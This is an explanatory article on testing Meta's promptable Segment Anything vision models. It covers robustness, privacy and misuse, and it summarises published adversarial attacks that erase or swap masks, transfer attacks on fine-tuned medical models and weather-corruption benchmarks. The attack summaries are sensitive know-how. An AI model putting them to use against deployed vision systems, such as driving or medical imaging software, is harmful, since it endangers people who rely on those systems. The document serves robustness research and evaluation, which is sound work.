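# Robustness, privacy and misuse testing of promptable vision models

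## What promptable vision models are and why they are tested

Image segmentation means working out which pixels in an image belong to which object. Given a photograph of a street, an image classifier returns a label such as "bus", an object detector draws a rectangle around the bus, and a segmentation model returns a mask, which is the set of pixels it assigns to the bus. Measuring a tumour on a scan or replacing the background behind a dancer requires this level of detail.

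A promptable segmentation model outlines whatever the user picks out by clicking on an object, drawing a box around it or typing a short phrase. Older segmentation models mostly worked from a fixed list of categories and could not outline objects missing from it. The best-known promptable models are Meta's Segment Anything Models: SAM (April 2023), SAM 2 (2024), SAM 3 (November 2025) and SAM 3.1 (March 2026). Meta offers all four for download, so other people can build them into their own systems.

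### One photograph, one click

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) defines the original model's task as returning a valid mask for any prompt, even an ambiguous one. For example, a click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it. A mask of either is valid, but a shapeless blob across both is not.

SAM first rescales the photograph and pads the shorter side to make a square of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The image encoder, a large neural network, then turns the square into an image embedding, a numerical description of the picture. The embedding is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with 256 numbers in each, or about a million numbers. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, though its numbers also reflect other parts of the picture. This step takes the most computation, but SAM runs it only once per photograph because it doesn't depend on the prompt.

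When the user clicks on the shirt, the prompt encoder converts the click into 256 numbers that record where it fell and whether it marks a point inside or outside the object. A box becomes two such sets of numbers, one for its top-left corner and one for its bottom-right. The mask decoder then combines the click's numbers with the embedding. Each of its two layers updates the click's numbers with information from the grid, and the grid with information from the click. The decoder then enlarges the grid and computes the probability that each location belongs to the object. The locations that pass a threshold form the mask. The process takes about 50 milliseconds in a web browser on an ordinary processor, because the decoder needs less than 1 per cent of the image encoder's computation.

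SAM returns three masks for a single click because Mintun and colleagues found that nested objects seldom go deeper than whole, part and subpart (for example, a person, their shirt and its pocket). SAM ranks the masks by estimating each one's intersection over union (IoU) with the object's true outline. IoU is the area where two masks overlap divided by their combined area. If SAM's mask and the true outline each cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, their combined area is 120 pixels and the IoU is 0.67. SAM has to estimate the IoU because it has no true outline to compare with. Testers usually have one, and the mean IoU over many cases (mIoU) is the usual score for a segmentation model.

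SAM is fast because its encoder processes each image once and its decoder reuses the resulting embedding for every prompt. Anything that corrupts the embedding, such as rain on the lens or an attacker's change to the pixels, could therefore also corrupt the answers to later prompts. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

SAM's training dataset, SA-1B, holds 11 million photographs and 1.1 billion masks, roughly 100 per photograph and 400 times as many masks as any earlier segmentation dataset. No team could draw that many by hand, so annotators worked with early versions of SAM to produce the first 10.2 million. Mintun and colleagues retrained the model as these masks came in, and a late version then generated the rest automatically. The released dataset contains only the automatic masks, so the standard SAM was trained on masks made by an earlier version.

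To check the quality, professional annotators corrected every mask in 500 random photographs. In 94 per cent of cases, the IoU between the automatic and the corrected mask was above 90 per cent. This is reassuring, but the annotators started from the automatic masks and used the model's tools, which probably made the two sets of masks more similar. Mintun and colleagues also trained the standard model without data augmentation, the common practice of adding distorted copies of the training images. Whatever tolerance SAM has for blur and noise therefore came from the variety of the photographs.

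### From clicks to concepts

SAM handles one still image at a time. *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extends it to video, which the model processes as a stream of frames. The user marks an object in any frame, and SAM 2 follows it through the rest. To do this, the model keeps a memory bank with summaries of several recent frames and of the frames the user prompted. Before the decoder draws a mask for the current frame, a component called memory attention adjusts the frame's embedding using those memories. With a single image, the memory is empty and SAM 2 behaves much like SAM.

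Objects in videos can disappear behind other objects, so SAM 2 also estimates whether the target is visible in the current frame. SAM had no such output because its design assumes that a click always lands on something. SAM 2's memory introduces a new source of error because it is built partly from the model's own masks, so a wrong mask in one frame can lead to a wrong mask in the next. Ravi and colleagues show a clip in which SAM 2 loses track of a tongue after the second frame and a single new click recovers it, but a system running unattended has nobody to make that click.

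SAM 3 added support for concept prompts. A concept prompt is a short noun phrase, an example image region or both, and the model returns every object that matches it. Meta's *New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects* (2025) gives the example "red baseball cap", which produces a mask for each such cap in the picture or video. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the launch on 19 November.

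The model has two main parts, as Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe it. A detector finds the objects that match the phrase, and a tracker, which takes over the design of SAM 2, follows them from frame to frame. Both work from one shared image encoder, a newer network than the one in SAM. The detector splits its job into two estimates. One is the presence score, the probability that the concept appears anywhere in the image. The other, made separately for each candidate object, is the probability that this candidate matches if the concept is present. SAM 3 multiplies them:

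final score = presence score × candidate's own score

In an example with invented scores, a model might be given a photograph full of red woollen hats and the prompt "red baseball cap". It might score one hat 0.9 as a match, assuming the photograph contains caps. If the presence score is 0.1, the final score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, far below the 0.5 that Carion and colleagues require to count a detection in their own tests. The same presence score applies to every candidate in the image, so a wrongly low one would suppress every real cap.

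Carion and colleagues measured how well SAM 3 judges whether a concept is present in an image, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model is always right. Adding the presence component raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.82. In a separate set of training runs, adding up to 30 "hard negatives" per image (plausible phrases for things the image does not contain) raised it from 0.44 to 0.68. The two sets of runs are not directly comparable, but the choice of training phrases looks at least as important as the architecture.

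SAM 3 makes errors even on clean images. On Carion and colleagues' main image benchmark, which scores recognition and outlining together, it reaches 54.1, against 24.6 for the strongest rival and an estimated 72.8 for people. That is 74 per cent of human performance, though Carion and colleagues put it at 75 to 80 per cent in the model's code repository. For users who only click, SAM 3 performs about the same as the improved release of SAM 2, with an average IoU after one click of 66.1 per cent over 37 datasets, against 66.4 per cent. The new capability is mainly in the text prompts, as is much of what earlier tests could not have covered.

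The latest version mainly improves speed. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), dated 27 March, describes a "drop-in replacement" that tracks up to 16 objects in one pass. This doubles the rate for videos with a moderate number of objects, from 16 to 32 frames per second on a single H100, a data-centre chip. SAM 3 tracked each object separately, without sharing information between them. SAM 3.1 processes them jointly, which according to Meta improves accuracy in crowded scenes. Testers therefore have reason to check whether a mistake about one object can now affect its neighbours, and they can't assume that results for SAM 3's tracking also hold for SAM 3.1.

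### How one model's faults reach other systems

Researchers took up SAM quickly. By 2024, Ravi and colleagues could cite several projects that applied it to medical imaging, along with others in remote sensing and the detection of camouflaged objects. *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* (Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues, 2024) points to research on intelligent vehicles and gives such critical uses as a reason to study the model's robustness. Meta announced SAM 3 effects for its video-editing app, Edits, and people can use the model there, according to heise online's *Meta SAM 3 and 3D available as open models*. A mistake in a vehicle or a hospital could do much more harm than a ragged outline in an edited video.

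It is harder to say how many systems now depend on the models. In August 2026 the download page for Meta's *SAM 3.1* showed 79,176 downloads over the previous month, 12 fine-tuned versions (copies trained further for a particular purpose) and 7 compressed ones. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because one engineer may download the same file many times and a single download may end up in a product with millions of users. Still, the figures show that people are downloading and adapting the newest model.

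A company that downloads SAM gets the same encoder as everybody else, along with any weakness in it. Fine-tuning may or may not remove the weakness, and the company won't know until it tests. Fine-tuning is common in specialist fields because it is necessary there. Meta acknowledges, for example, that SAM 3 struggles with terms such as "platelet" until someone trains it on suitable examples. Attackers can also study the public model at leisure and then try what they have learned on the systems built from it.

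Faults also spread from one program to another. Mintun and colleagues designed SAM to be a component of larger systems. In such a system, a detector supplies a box, SAM returns a mask, and a third program uses the mask, for instance to reconstruct the object in three dimensions. The third program usually cannot independently check whether the mask is good. In their own fairness tests, the developers found that SAM segments people about equally well across groups, but they warned that biases may still arise once it is part of a larger system.

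A model's flaws can also spread through training data, where they are least visible. Many teams, including Meta's, use SAM to draw the masks from which other models learn. SAM helped annotators label the videos for SAM 2, and SAM 2 drew the first candidate masks for SAM 3, which people then checked. Ravi and colleagues had annotators label SAM 2's evaluation videos frame by frame with the older SAM and manual tools, so that the reference masks would not be biased towards SAM 2's own output. Teams with less money for annotators may skip this precaution.

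### Failure, exposure and misuse

Tests of these models address three different questions, and it is easy to run them together.

Some tests check whether the model fails to give its user a correct mask. The cause may be fog, a poor camera, an attacker who altered the image, or a copy of the model that someone tampered with before the user downloaded it. Testers can usually measure how bad the failure is by comparing the mask with a correct one.

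Privacy tests measure whether a model reveals information about people, such as the name that goes with a face or whether a particular photograph was among its training images. This harm can occur even when the mask is perfect, so IoU is of little help, and the person harmed is often someone who never used the model. The tester needs to know how often the model is right about a person and how often a guess would have been right.

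Misuse testing examines whether a model helps someone do harm. The model works as its developers intended, but the user does something harmful with the result, such as cutting a stranger out of a photograph and placing him in a false scene. Greater accuracy makes this problem worse, even though it helps honest users. Harmful and honest uses often share a first step. For example, the Segment Anything Playground, Meta's website for trying out SAM 3, has a template that pixelates faces and licence plates. The software must find every face in a video before it can blur them all, and someone who wanted to follow those people would also start by finding their faces.

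In April 2024 Jankowski and colleagues tested aspects of robustness, privacy and misuse in the original SAM. They compared its masks on ordinary dashboard photographs with those on the same scenes under simulated snow, darkness and raindrops. They also entered celebrities' names as prompts for grids of nine faces, a test relevant to both privacy and misuse, and computed small changes to images intended to destroy the masks. Their study covers misuse least thoroughly because they did not carry out any harmful task from start to finish.

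Its face test also involved a second model, because SAM's released code took no text. Jankowski and colleagues used LangSAM, an open-source tool in which a detector called GroundingDINO turns the words into a box and SAM outlines what is inside. They accept that much of any bias towards particular names could come from the detector. SAM 3 has a different image encoder and reads text itself, so the 2024 results do not describe the current model, but the three experiments are still worth repeating on it.

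## Choosing the attacker, the limits and the score

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker computes to make a model fail. In *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, Croce and Hein (2023) attacked the original SAM by changing each colour value in a photograph by at most one level out of 255, which lowered the model's mIoU from 60 to 17 per cent. Under the same limit, a single perturbation designed to work on every photograph lowered it only to 59 per cent.

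Both experiments used the same model and the same size of change, but the attacker had seen the picture in only one of them. A robustness score therefore means little until the tester has specified who the attacker is, how much they may alter and what the score compares. Security researchers call the assumptions about the attacker a threat model.

Most of the experiments in this section date from 2023 and 2024 and used the original SAM, so their figures are out of date. The choices behind them still apply to SAM 3.

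### What the attacker can get hold of

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would do more damage to the mask. The results, called gradients, make an attack efficient. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and must either develop the attack on a similar model or learn from the target model's answers to queries.

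White-box access is realistic for the public SAM models because anyone can download them. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the modest assumption that the attacker has SAM 3's public weights and some public images. Such an attacker also has white-box access to any product that runs the model unchanged.

Many companies adapt SAM before using it. They usually fine-tune its image encoder on their own data, then train a new prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*). The attacker has the original encoder but not the fine-tuned one, and the gradients of the two can point in quite different directions.

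Xia and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning protects a product built on SAM. Using only the public SAM, they attacked a version that other researchers had adapted to outline organs in abdominal CT scans. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is similar to IoU and usually a little higher. A standard attack cut the score from 82 to 41 per cent. An attack designed to allow for the unknown fine-tuning cut it to 5 per cent, without using any of the scans the product was trained on. On a version of SAM adapted to find camouflaged objects in ordinary photographs, the standard attack was almost as effective as the specially designed one. Fine-tuning seems to protect a product more when its images look less like the ones SAM was trained on, but even then the protection seems unreliable.

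That evidence comes from only three adapted models. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) still describes attack transfer from SAM's encoder to downstream models as neither guaranteed nor well verified.

The substitute model also has to be similar enough to the target. Jankowski and colleagues tried an attack built on a group of older segmentation networks, one of which had 44.5 million parameters, compared with SAM's 636 million. The attack barely changed SAM's masks, with an IoU of 93 to 96 per cent between the masks before and after. The researchers suspect the substitutes were too unlike SAM.

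An attacker may have no useful substitute model, only a website that accepts pictures and returns masks. Score-based attacks follow small changes in the model's numerical confidence, while decision-based attacks use only its final answer. According to Xia and colleagues, both need thousands of queries, which makes them slow and conspicuous. SAM's design adds to the computation because every altered picture needs a new embedding. But a mask provides more information than a single label would, since the attacker can watch it shrink. The only query-based attack that Jankowski and colleagues tried left an IoU of 67 per cent, even though its mean squared change to the image was more than 200 times that of their white-box attacks. This attack clearly failed, but it was one method in 2024, and others may do better.

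Testers often assume white-box access, even when a real attacker wouldn't have it, to find out how bad the failure can get. A very poor white-box score is a good reason to investigate a product built on the model, but it doesn't measure how often that product will fail.

### What the attacker wants and what they know

The attacker's simplest goal is to erase the mask. SAM includes a pixel in the mask if its score is above zero. In *Attack-SAM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pushed the scores down towards −10, a typical value for background, and the mask disappeared. Pushing the scores up enlarged the mask, which in one example grew to cover the whole picture.

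The researchers could also choose which mask the model returned. They moved and flipped masks, produced circles and squares, and made a click on a dog return the outline of a cow from another photograph. These masks were less clean than the erasures, with small specks in the wrong places. When the researchers tried to replace a dog's mask with a mask of a person's legs, part of the dog remained.

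An attacker who wants to go unnoticed may not want to erase everything. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) pointed out in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, which predates SAM, that attacks often damage the output so badly that people can easily spot them. Their own attacks change the target and try to preserve the rest, for instance by making an object blend into its surroundings. With SAM 3, an attacker can also attack the presence score to make the model treat the named concept as absent from the picture.

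The attacker's goal affects the scoring. If the attacker wants to erase a mask, low overlap with the original mask is a success. If the attacker wants the model to produce a mask of a cow instead, the same low overlap could come from a cow mask or a meaningless one, so the tester must also measure overlap with the intended cow mask.

The tester then has to decide what the attacker knows. Early attacks on SAM assumed that the attacker knew both the photograph and the exact point where the user would click. Shen, Li and Wang (2024) argue in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* that this is unrealistic. Their objection is reasonable, since an attacker rarely controls where another person clicks. In their version, the attacker picks a rectangle around an object and tries to make SAM fail wherever the user clicks inside it.

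When Attack-SAM was aimed at the centre of the rectangle and the click then fell at random elsewhere in it, a budget of 2/255 left an mIoU of 21 per cent. An attack aimed at a grid of points across the rectangle left 3 per cent. At 8/255 the figures were 4 and 2 per cent, so with the larger budget it hardly mattered that the attacker didn't know where the click would be.

Croce and Hein attack the embedding that all prompts share, making it as different as possible from the original, so their attacker doesn't need to know the prompt but still needs to see the photograph. An attacker who knows neither needs a universal perturbation, which is one fixed change for many images. This is the hardest case for the attacker at small budgets, as the fall of only one percentage point showed. At 8/255, however, Croce and Hein's universal perturbation reduced mIoU to 11 per cent, compared with 7 per cent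 for changes tailored to each photograph.

In a fourth combination, the attacker knows the prompt but not the image. This would fit a camera system that uses the prompt "person" on every frame, though it seems unlikely when someone is clicking on photographs. If the system has a defence, the tester must also decide whether the attacker knows about it.

All the attacks in this section are digital, meaning the attacker edits the image file or video frame before the model receives it. This is easy for someone who uploads a picture to a website but much harder in a car, where the attacker would have to alter the image between the camera and the software. Shen and colleagues mention hiding traffic signs from autonomous vehicles as a possible danger, but their experiments don't show that anyone could do it from the roadside.

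A physical attack, such as a printed sticker on a sign, has to work after printing changes its colours and a camera photographs it from a new angle in different light. Some digital attacks are too fragile for that. When Jankowski and colleagues added random noise to images they had already attacked, one of their two white-box attacks quickly lost its effect, while the other survived a small amount. Random noise is still a much easier test than being printed and photographed. A physical attacker also works within different limits, because a sticker may be visible as long as nobody finds it suspicious.

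### How much the attacker may change

The attacker is usually limited by a perturbation budget, which is the largest change allowed to any colour value. Without a limit, the attacker could paint the whole picture black. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 10/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 10. Zhou and colleagues use this budget for SAM 3 and also try others from 2/255 to 32/255.

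Very small budgets can be unrealistic. *On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) goes down to 0.5/255, or half a level. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so an attacker couldn't save the altered image without rounding the change.

The largest change is only one way to measure size. Another is the mean squared change: square the change at each pixel, then take the average. A tester can also count the pixels that the attacker altered. These measures can disagree, even on a grey image of three by three pixels in which every pixel has the value 100:

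| Attack | Largest change | Mean squared change | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A raises all nine pixels to 103 | 3 | 9 × 3² / 9 = 9 | 9 |
| B raises the centre pixel to 106 | 6 | 6² / 9 = 4 | 1 |

Attack A is smaller by largest change, and attack B is smaller by the other two measures. A limit of 5/255 on the largest change would allow A and exclude B, while a limit of 5 on the mean squared change would do the reverse.

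The same thing happened when Jankowski and colleagues compared their version of a standard attack with their own attack, FIGA. The standard attack spread small changes over the whole image, with a mean squared change of 13 and a largest change of 11.6 levels on average. FIGA concentrated on 2,653 pixels at each step. Its mean squared change was 7, but its largest change averaged 254 levels, almost the full distance from black to white. The researchers present FIGA as the less noticeable attack, but its largest change, the measure most other researchers use, is far outside any normal budget.

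None of the three numbers measures what people can see. A change of 8 levels may be visible in a clear sky but not in a hedge. If visibility matters, testers should show the pictures to people.

The number of steps an attack can take is also a limit. Zhang and colleagues kept the budget at 8/255 and compared an attack that adjusts the image once with one that adjusts it ten times. The mIoU was 0.48 after one adjustment and 0.05 after ten, so a model that withstands a short attack may still fail against a longer one. Croce and Hein used 100 steps and still called that a small amount of computation, since attacks in this field often use thousands.

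### What the score compares

Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels and the model's mask covers 900, of which 800 are on the object. The IoU is the shared area divided by the combined area, 800/(1,000 + 900 − 800), or 0.73. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, 1,600/1,900, or 0.84. Papers that use Dice will therefore seem to report better masks than papers that use IoU, even when the masks are identical.

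Counting correct pixels would give this mask an even higher score. In a photograph of a million pixels, it gets only 300 wrong, so it would score 99.97 per cent. Most of the correct pixels are background outside the requested object.

IoU scores can also include the background. Huang and colleagues calculate one IoU for the object and another for everything else, then average the two. On photographs from SA-1B, one of their strongest attacks lowered the object's IoU from 0.91 to 0.23, but the average fell only from 0.95 to 0.61 because the background's IoU stayed at 0.98. Zhang and colleagues also report "mIoU", but they average over masks and leave the background out, so readers can't compare the two papers' figures directly.

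To calculate any IoU, the tester also needs a reference mask to treat as the right answer. Croce and Hein used labels from ADE20K, a public dataset with detailed annotations. SAM scored 60 per cent against those labels before any attack. Zhou and colleagues also compare SAM 3's masks with the datasets' annotations.

Zhang and colleagues, Jankowski and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues instead used the mask that SAM drew on the clean image as the reference. Shen and colleagues call this mask the "ground truth". The score without an attack is then 1.0 by definition, however bad the mask is. If an attack leaves the mask in the example above unchanged, the mask scores 1.0, although its IoU with the real object is still 0.73. The score therefore measures the output's stability under attack rather than its correctness.

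Stability is worth measuring because it needs no human labels, so testers can use any photographs, and because it separates the effect of the attack from mistakes the model was already making. However, a score of 1.0 does not mean that the segmentation is perfect. Stability can also drop when both masks are valid, for example if a click on a shirt selects the shirt before the attack and the whole person afterwards.

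The result depends on which of SAM's three masks the tester scored. Croce and Hein used the mask that SAM rated highest. Huang and colleagues used the one closest to the annotation, which measures SAM's best mask but assumes a user who always picks correctly. An attack that only made SAM rank its masks wrongly would lower the first score but not the second.

Even a dataset's annotations aren't always independent of the model being tested. SAM was trained on SA-1B's machine-made masks, which probably helps explain why Huang and colleagues found a clean IoU of 0.91 for objects in SA-1B but only 0.60 in KITTI, a set of street scenes that predates SAM. Street scenes may also be harder to segment.

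### The controls a reader should look for

Testers should report the clean score next to the attacked one, because similar attacked scores can hide very different drops. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, one attack lowered SAM's IoU to 0.23 on SA-1B, a drop of 0.68, and to 0.19 on KITTI, a drop of 0.41. SAM had already been doing poorly on KITTI before the attack.

Testers should also try random noise of the same size as the attack. If the budget is 10/255, they can move every pixel value up or down by 10 levels at random. If this does nearly as much damage as the attack, the model has a general problem with noise, and the attacker's calculations added little. The noise has to go on the clean image. Jankowski and colleagues added noise to attacked images, which tested how easily the attack broke, though they also found that SAM could segment images with quite heavy noise.

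A useless model doesn't always score zero. A mask that covers the entire picture has an IoU of 0.30 with an object that fills 30 per cent of it. On the average that Huang and colleagues use, an empty mask for an object that fills 4 per cent of the picture scores (0 + 0.96)/2, or 0.48. Their score under attack, 0.61, is closer to 0.48 than to the 0.95 they report without an attack. Tests of face recognition also need a chance baseline, which depends on how many faces the model has to choose from.

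Testing an attack with one prompt per object is not enough, because a different prompt may produce a better mask. Jankowski and colleagues computed their FIGA attack for the prompt "person", which left an IoU of 1.7 per cent. With the prompt "human", the same attack left 19 per cent, although the new word changed only the box that the separate detector gave SAM. Zhou and colleagues tested SAM 3 on video and found that extra clicks improved the attacked masks a little but left them very poor. Under attack, mIoU averaged 7 per cent with one click and 20 per cent with five, compared with clean scores of 75 and 83 per cent.

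Finally, readers need the spread as well as the mean. When Jankowski and colleagues tried their other white-box attack with the prompt "human", the IoU over 100 images averaged 5.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 19.6. These figures would fit a case in which 92 masks vanished and the other eight kept an IoU of about 71 per cent. The mean alone would not show those eight failures, which matter to an attacker who needs one particular object to disappear.

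Results can vary between images even when they barely vary between runs. Zhou and colleagues repeated their attack with other random seeds, which changed the sample of data, and got nearly the same results. This suggests that their first result wasn't luck, but it doesn't show whether some images resist the attack. Counting masks can also make a test look larger than it is. Croce and Hein scored 589 masks from only 100 photographs, and all the masks in one photograph faced the same perturbation, so the uncertainty is closer to that of 100 trials than of 589.

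## Testing under bad weather, blur and noise

Fog lowers a photograph's contrast, a moving camera blurs it, and a cheap sensor in poor light adds grain. Testers call such damage, which needs no attacker, corruption. They usually create it artificially to compare the same scene with and without it. Real weather is also hard to grade by severity. *Robustness of Segment Anything Model (SAM) for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Shan and Zhang, 2023) uses synthetic weather partly because light rain is difficult to tell from moderate rain in a photograph, and existing datasets often don't record the severity.

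Testers commonly degrade images either by applying a filter at increasing strength or by having a neural network redraw the whole scene in different weather. The results for the original SAM are from 2023 and 2024 and are now of historical interest.

### Filters of graded strength

Most of these tests use a set of corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. The standard version has 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Gaussian noise, for example, adds a random amount to every colour value. Zoom blur averages the photograph with enlarged copies of itself, as if the camera had moved quickly forward during the exposure. The tester prompts the model on the clean image and on every corrupted copy, then compares each mask with the same annotation.

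Huang and colleagues ran all 75 combinations on 11,186 photographs from SA-1B and 200 KITTI street scenes, using a single click as the prompt. They concluded that SAM was remarkably robust except to blur. That conclusion is partly due to their main average IoU, which includes the background. Under the strongest Gaussian noise on SA-1B, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.87, but the IoU for the object alone fell from 0.91 to 0.75.

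The table gives the object's IoU at the highest severity. The first two columns come from Huang and colleagues, and the third comes from Shan and Zhang, who used 100 photographs from the driving dataset BDD100K.

| Corruption | SA-1B | KITTI | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Fog | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Brightness | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Frost | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Snow | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
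| Rain | not tested | not tested | 0.44 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.75 | 0.48 | not tested |
| Motion blur | 0.61 | 0.40 | not tested |
| Zoom blur | 0.29 | 0.37 | not tested |

Zoom blur is by far the most damaging corruption on SA-1B, where even its mildest level lowers the IoU to 0.38. Some of this drop may come from a mismatch between the blurred image and its annotation. The blur adds enlarged copies of the photograph, which spread an object's edge outwards, while the annotation still follows the edge in the sharp photograph, so the correct outline is unclear. *SAM Meets Robotic Surgery* (2023), a study of surgical images, left out a corruption called elastic transformation because it distorts the image so that it no longer lines up with its masks, but Huang and colleagues included it.

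Blur also degrades the masks of small objects more, presumably because a smear of a given width covers a larger share of them. Huang and colleagues split the KITTI objects in each image into a larger and a smaller half. At the highest severity, defocus blur lowered the averaged score by 0.04 for the larger objects and by 0.16 for the smaller ones. In a driving system, good masks of the road and nearby cars therefore don't guarantee that SAM will also outline a distant cyclist.

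Some of the smaller differences in the KITTI column are probably measurement noise. Huang and colleagues report a clean object IoU of 0.60 in their attack experiments and 0.57 in their corruption experiments, on what appear to be the same 200 images. They pick the object and the click at random, which could easily explain the gap. If so, a change of 0.01 under fog is very weak evidence of a real effect.

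Shan and Zhang used a more generous procedure. They had SAM outline everything it could find in each photograph and then, for every annotated object, kept the mask that overlapped it most. This counts a good mask even if a user's click would have produced a different one. Even so, heavy rain lowered SAM's score by 27.7 percentage points. Their text lists 21.9 per cent as the largest drop at the highest severity, but their table shows that figure for snow.

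The results also show that severity levels are not evenly spaced. Rain lowered the score only from 0.72 to 0.67 over the first two levels, then to 0.49 at the third. Level-three rain was worse than level-five fog, and snow scored slightly higher at level five than at level four. Testers who report that a model is "robust up to severity three" have to name the corruption, and they should look at the pictures to see how bad level three is.

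Other early studies had broadly similar findings about blur. Shan and Zhang report that a 2023 study by Qiao and colleagues tested SAM on 15 corruptions and found it robust to most, with zoom blur the exception. Jankowski and colleagues cite another study in which SAM was especially sensitive to Gaussian blur, radial blur and chromatic aberration (coloured fringes produced by a lens).

*SAM Meets Robotic Surgery* reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested SAM with box prompts on 18 corruptions at five severities, and performance fell significantly under most of the corruptions. Part of the disagreement may be because surgical images look very different from the everyday photographs in SA-1B. The choice of score may also contribute, since Huang and colleagues' own object figures are less reassuring than their summary.

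*Segment-Anything Models Achieve Zero-shot Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) compares SAM with other models on Cityscapes, a set of dashboard photographs from various cities, under 19 types of corruption. Without any training on Cityscapes, SAM outperformed most of the convolutional networks (an older design) and came fairly close to two newer models that had been fully trained on it. SAM may therefore still be a reasonable choice for a buyer even if it loses a lot of accuracy in bad conditions.

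### Redrawing a street in other weather

Jankowski and colleagues objected that filters produce pictures no camera would take, and they considered Shan and Zhang's Photoshop-style rain far from realistic. They tested on Multi-weather-city, a dataset in which generative networks have redrawn Cityscapes photographs as snowy, wet or night-time scenes. Further versions add drops on the windscreen.

The testers first run SAM's automatic mode on the original photograph to outline everything in it. They keep the k largest masks, where k is a number they choose, and calculate the centre point of each. They then click on the same points in each redrawn version of the photograph, which gives one new mask per point. They calculate the IoU between each new mask and the original one and average the results for the image.

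These are the means over all images, with the standard deviation after each:

| Scene | Without drops | With drops |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | not reported | 0.76 ± 0.11 |
| Snow | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 0.54 ± 0.14 |
| Wet | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.57 ± 0.16 |
| Night | 0.70 ± 0.13 | 0.39 ± 0.14 |

The paper's text swaps two of these figures, giving 0.80 for night and 0.70 for wet roads. The table is probably right, since its values appear directly above the plotted results.

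Combined conditions can lower the score by more than the sum of their separate losses, which testing one condition at a time would miss. Drops alone lowered the score by 0.24 and night alone by 0.30, which would leave 0.46 if the losses added up, but the measured score with both was 0.39. Snow with drops also lowered the score by more than the sum, though wet roads with drops did not.

The table has no score for clicks on the unaltered photograph, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from the procedure. The original masks come from SAM's automatic mode and the new ones from single clicks, so the two could differ even if the photograph hadn't changed. A click in the middle of a bus might select a window, and the centre of a curved object may not lie on the object. The scores therefore probably overstate the effect of the weather.

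A second problem is that a generative network redraws every pixel, so it may shift the edge of a car or turn a kerb into a snowdrift. The correct mask then changes too, and SAM's score drops when it follows the new edge. Jankowski and colleagues recognise that the redrawing may change the masks but consider the effect minor. They could have checked this by having people outline some objects in the redrawn images.

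However, testing only the largest masks may make SAM look more robust than it is. In a street scene, these tend to be things like road, buildings and sky, whereas Huang and colleagues found that blur affects small objects most. The test may therefore miss the pedestrians and signs that matter most to a driver. The scores are useful for ranking conditions, but they are a poor estimate of how often SAM would fail in a car.

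### Do raindrops disturb texture?

Jankowski and colleagues argue that drops do damage because they change texture, the fine pattern on a surface, while snow, darkness and wet roads mostly change colours. They cite earlier research finding that SAM relies more on texture than on shape. If that is right, SAM would follow the broken pattern on a car door even though the car's outline was still visible.

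Their own results only partly fit this. The score was 0.76 with drops on an otherwise normal scene and 0.70 at night without drops. If night mainly changes colours, a change of colour lowered the score more than a change of texture.

Research on texture is also divided. *TextureSAM* (2025) starts from the opposite premise, that SAM favours shape, and presents a version trained to pay more attention to texture. *Quantifying the Limits of Segmentation Foundation Models* (2024) points to extensive evidence that convolutional networks favour texture, but SAM's encoder is a transformer, a different kind of network. *TextureSAM* cites work suggesting that transformers prioritise overall shape. The evidence from convolutional networks therefore can't establish whether SAM favours texture or shape.

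A drop also hides part of the scene, bends and blurs the rest, and adds a round edge of its own, and any of these effects could spoil a mask. Testers could separate them by replacing each drop with a plain grey disc of the same size, then with a patch that is only blurred, and then with one that keeps the edges but changes the surface pattern. The texture explanation is still a guess, but it would look much stronger if the third replacement caused most of the damage to the masks.

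### An attempted repair

There are two obvious remedies for a model that struggles with poor images. One is to clean up the image first, but restoration software usually aims to please the human eye, and its output may not help a segmentation model. The other is to fine-tune SAM on damaged images, which can make it forget what it learned from clean ones. Chen, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *RobustSAM*, tried to avoid both problems. (*RobustSAM* is a different work from *Robust SAM* (2025), which deals with deliberate attacks.)

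They left SAM's original weights unchanged and trained additional modules around them. During training, the original SAM processes a clear photograph while RobustSAM processes a damaged copy of it. The new modules learn to make the internal description of the damaged copy resemble that of the clear one. Training minimises a sum of three errors:

total error = feature mismatch + λ₁ × token mismatch + λ₂ × mask error

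The first term compares the grids of numbers from which the two models build their masks. The second compares their output tokens, the short lists of numbers that determine which pixels belong to the object. The third compares RobustSAM's mask with the annotation. The two λ values set the relative weights of the three terms.

One module treats image damage as a kind of visual style. It splits the feature grid into waves of different frequencies, then filters their strength (amplitude) and preserves their position (phase). The reasoning is that fog or noise mostly affects amplitude, while phase carries the structure of the scene.

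Chen and colleagues made 15 damaged copies of each of 43,000 images for training and testing, which gave 688,000 images including the originals. Training took 30 hours on eight A100 chips, which an ordinary university laboratory could manage.

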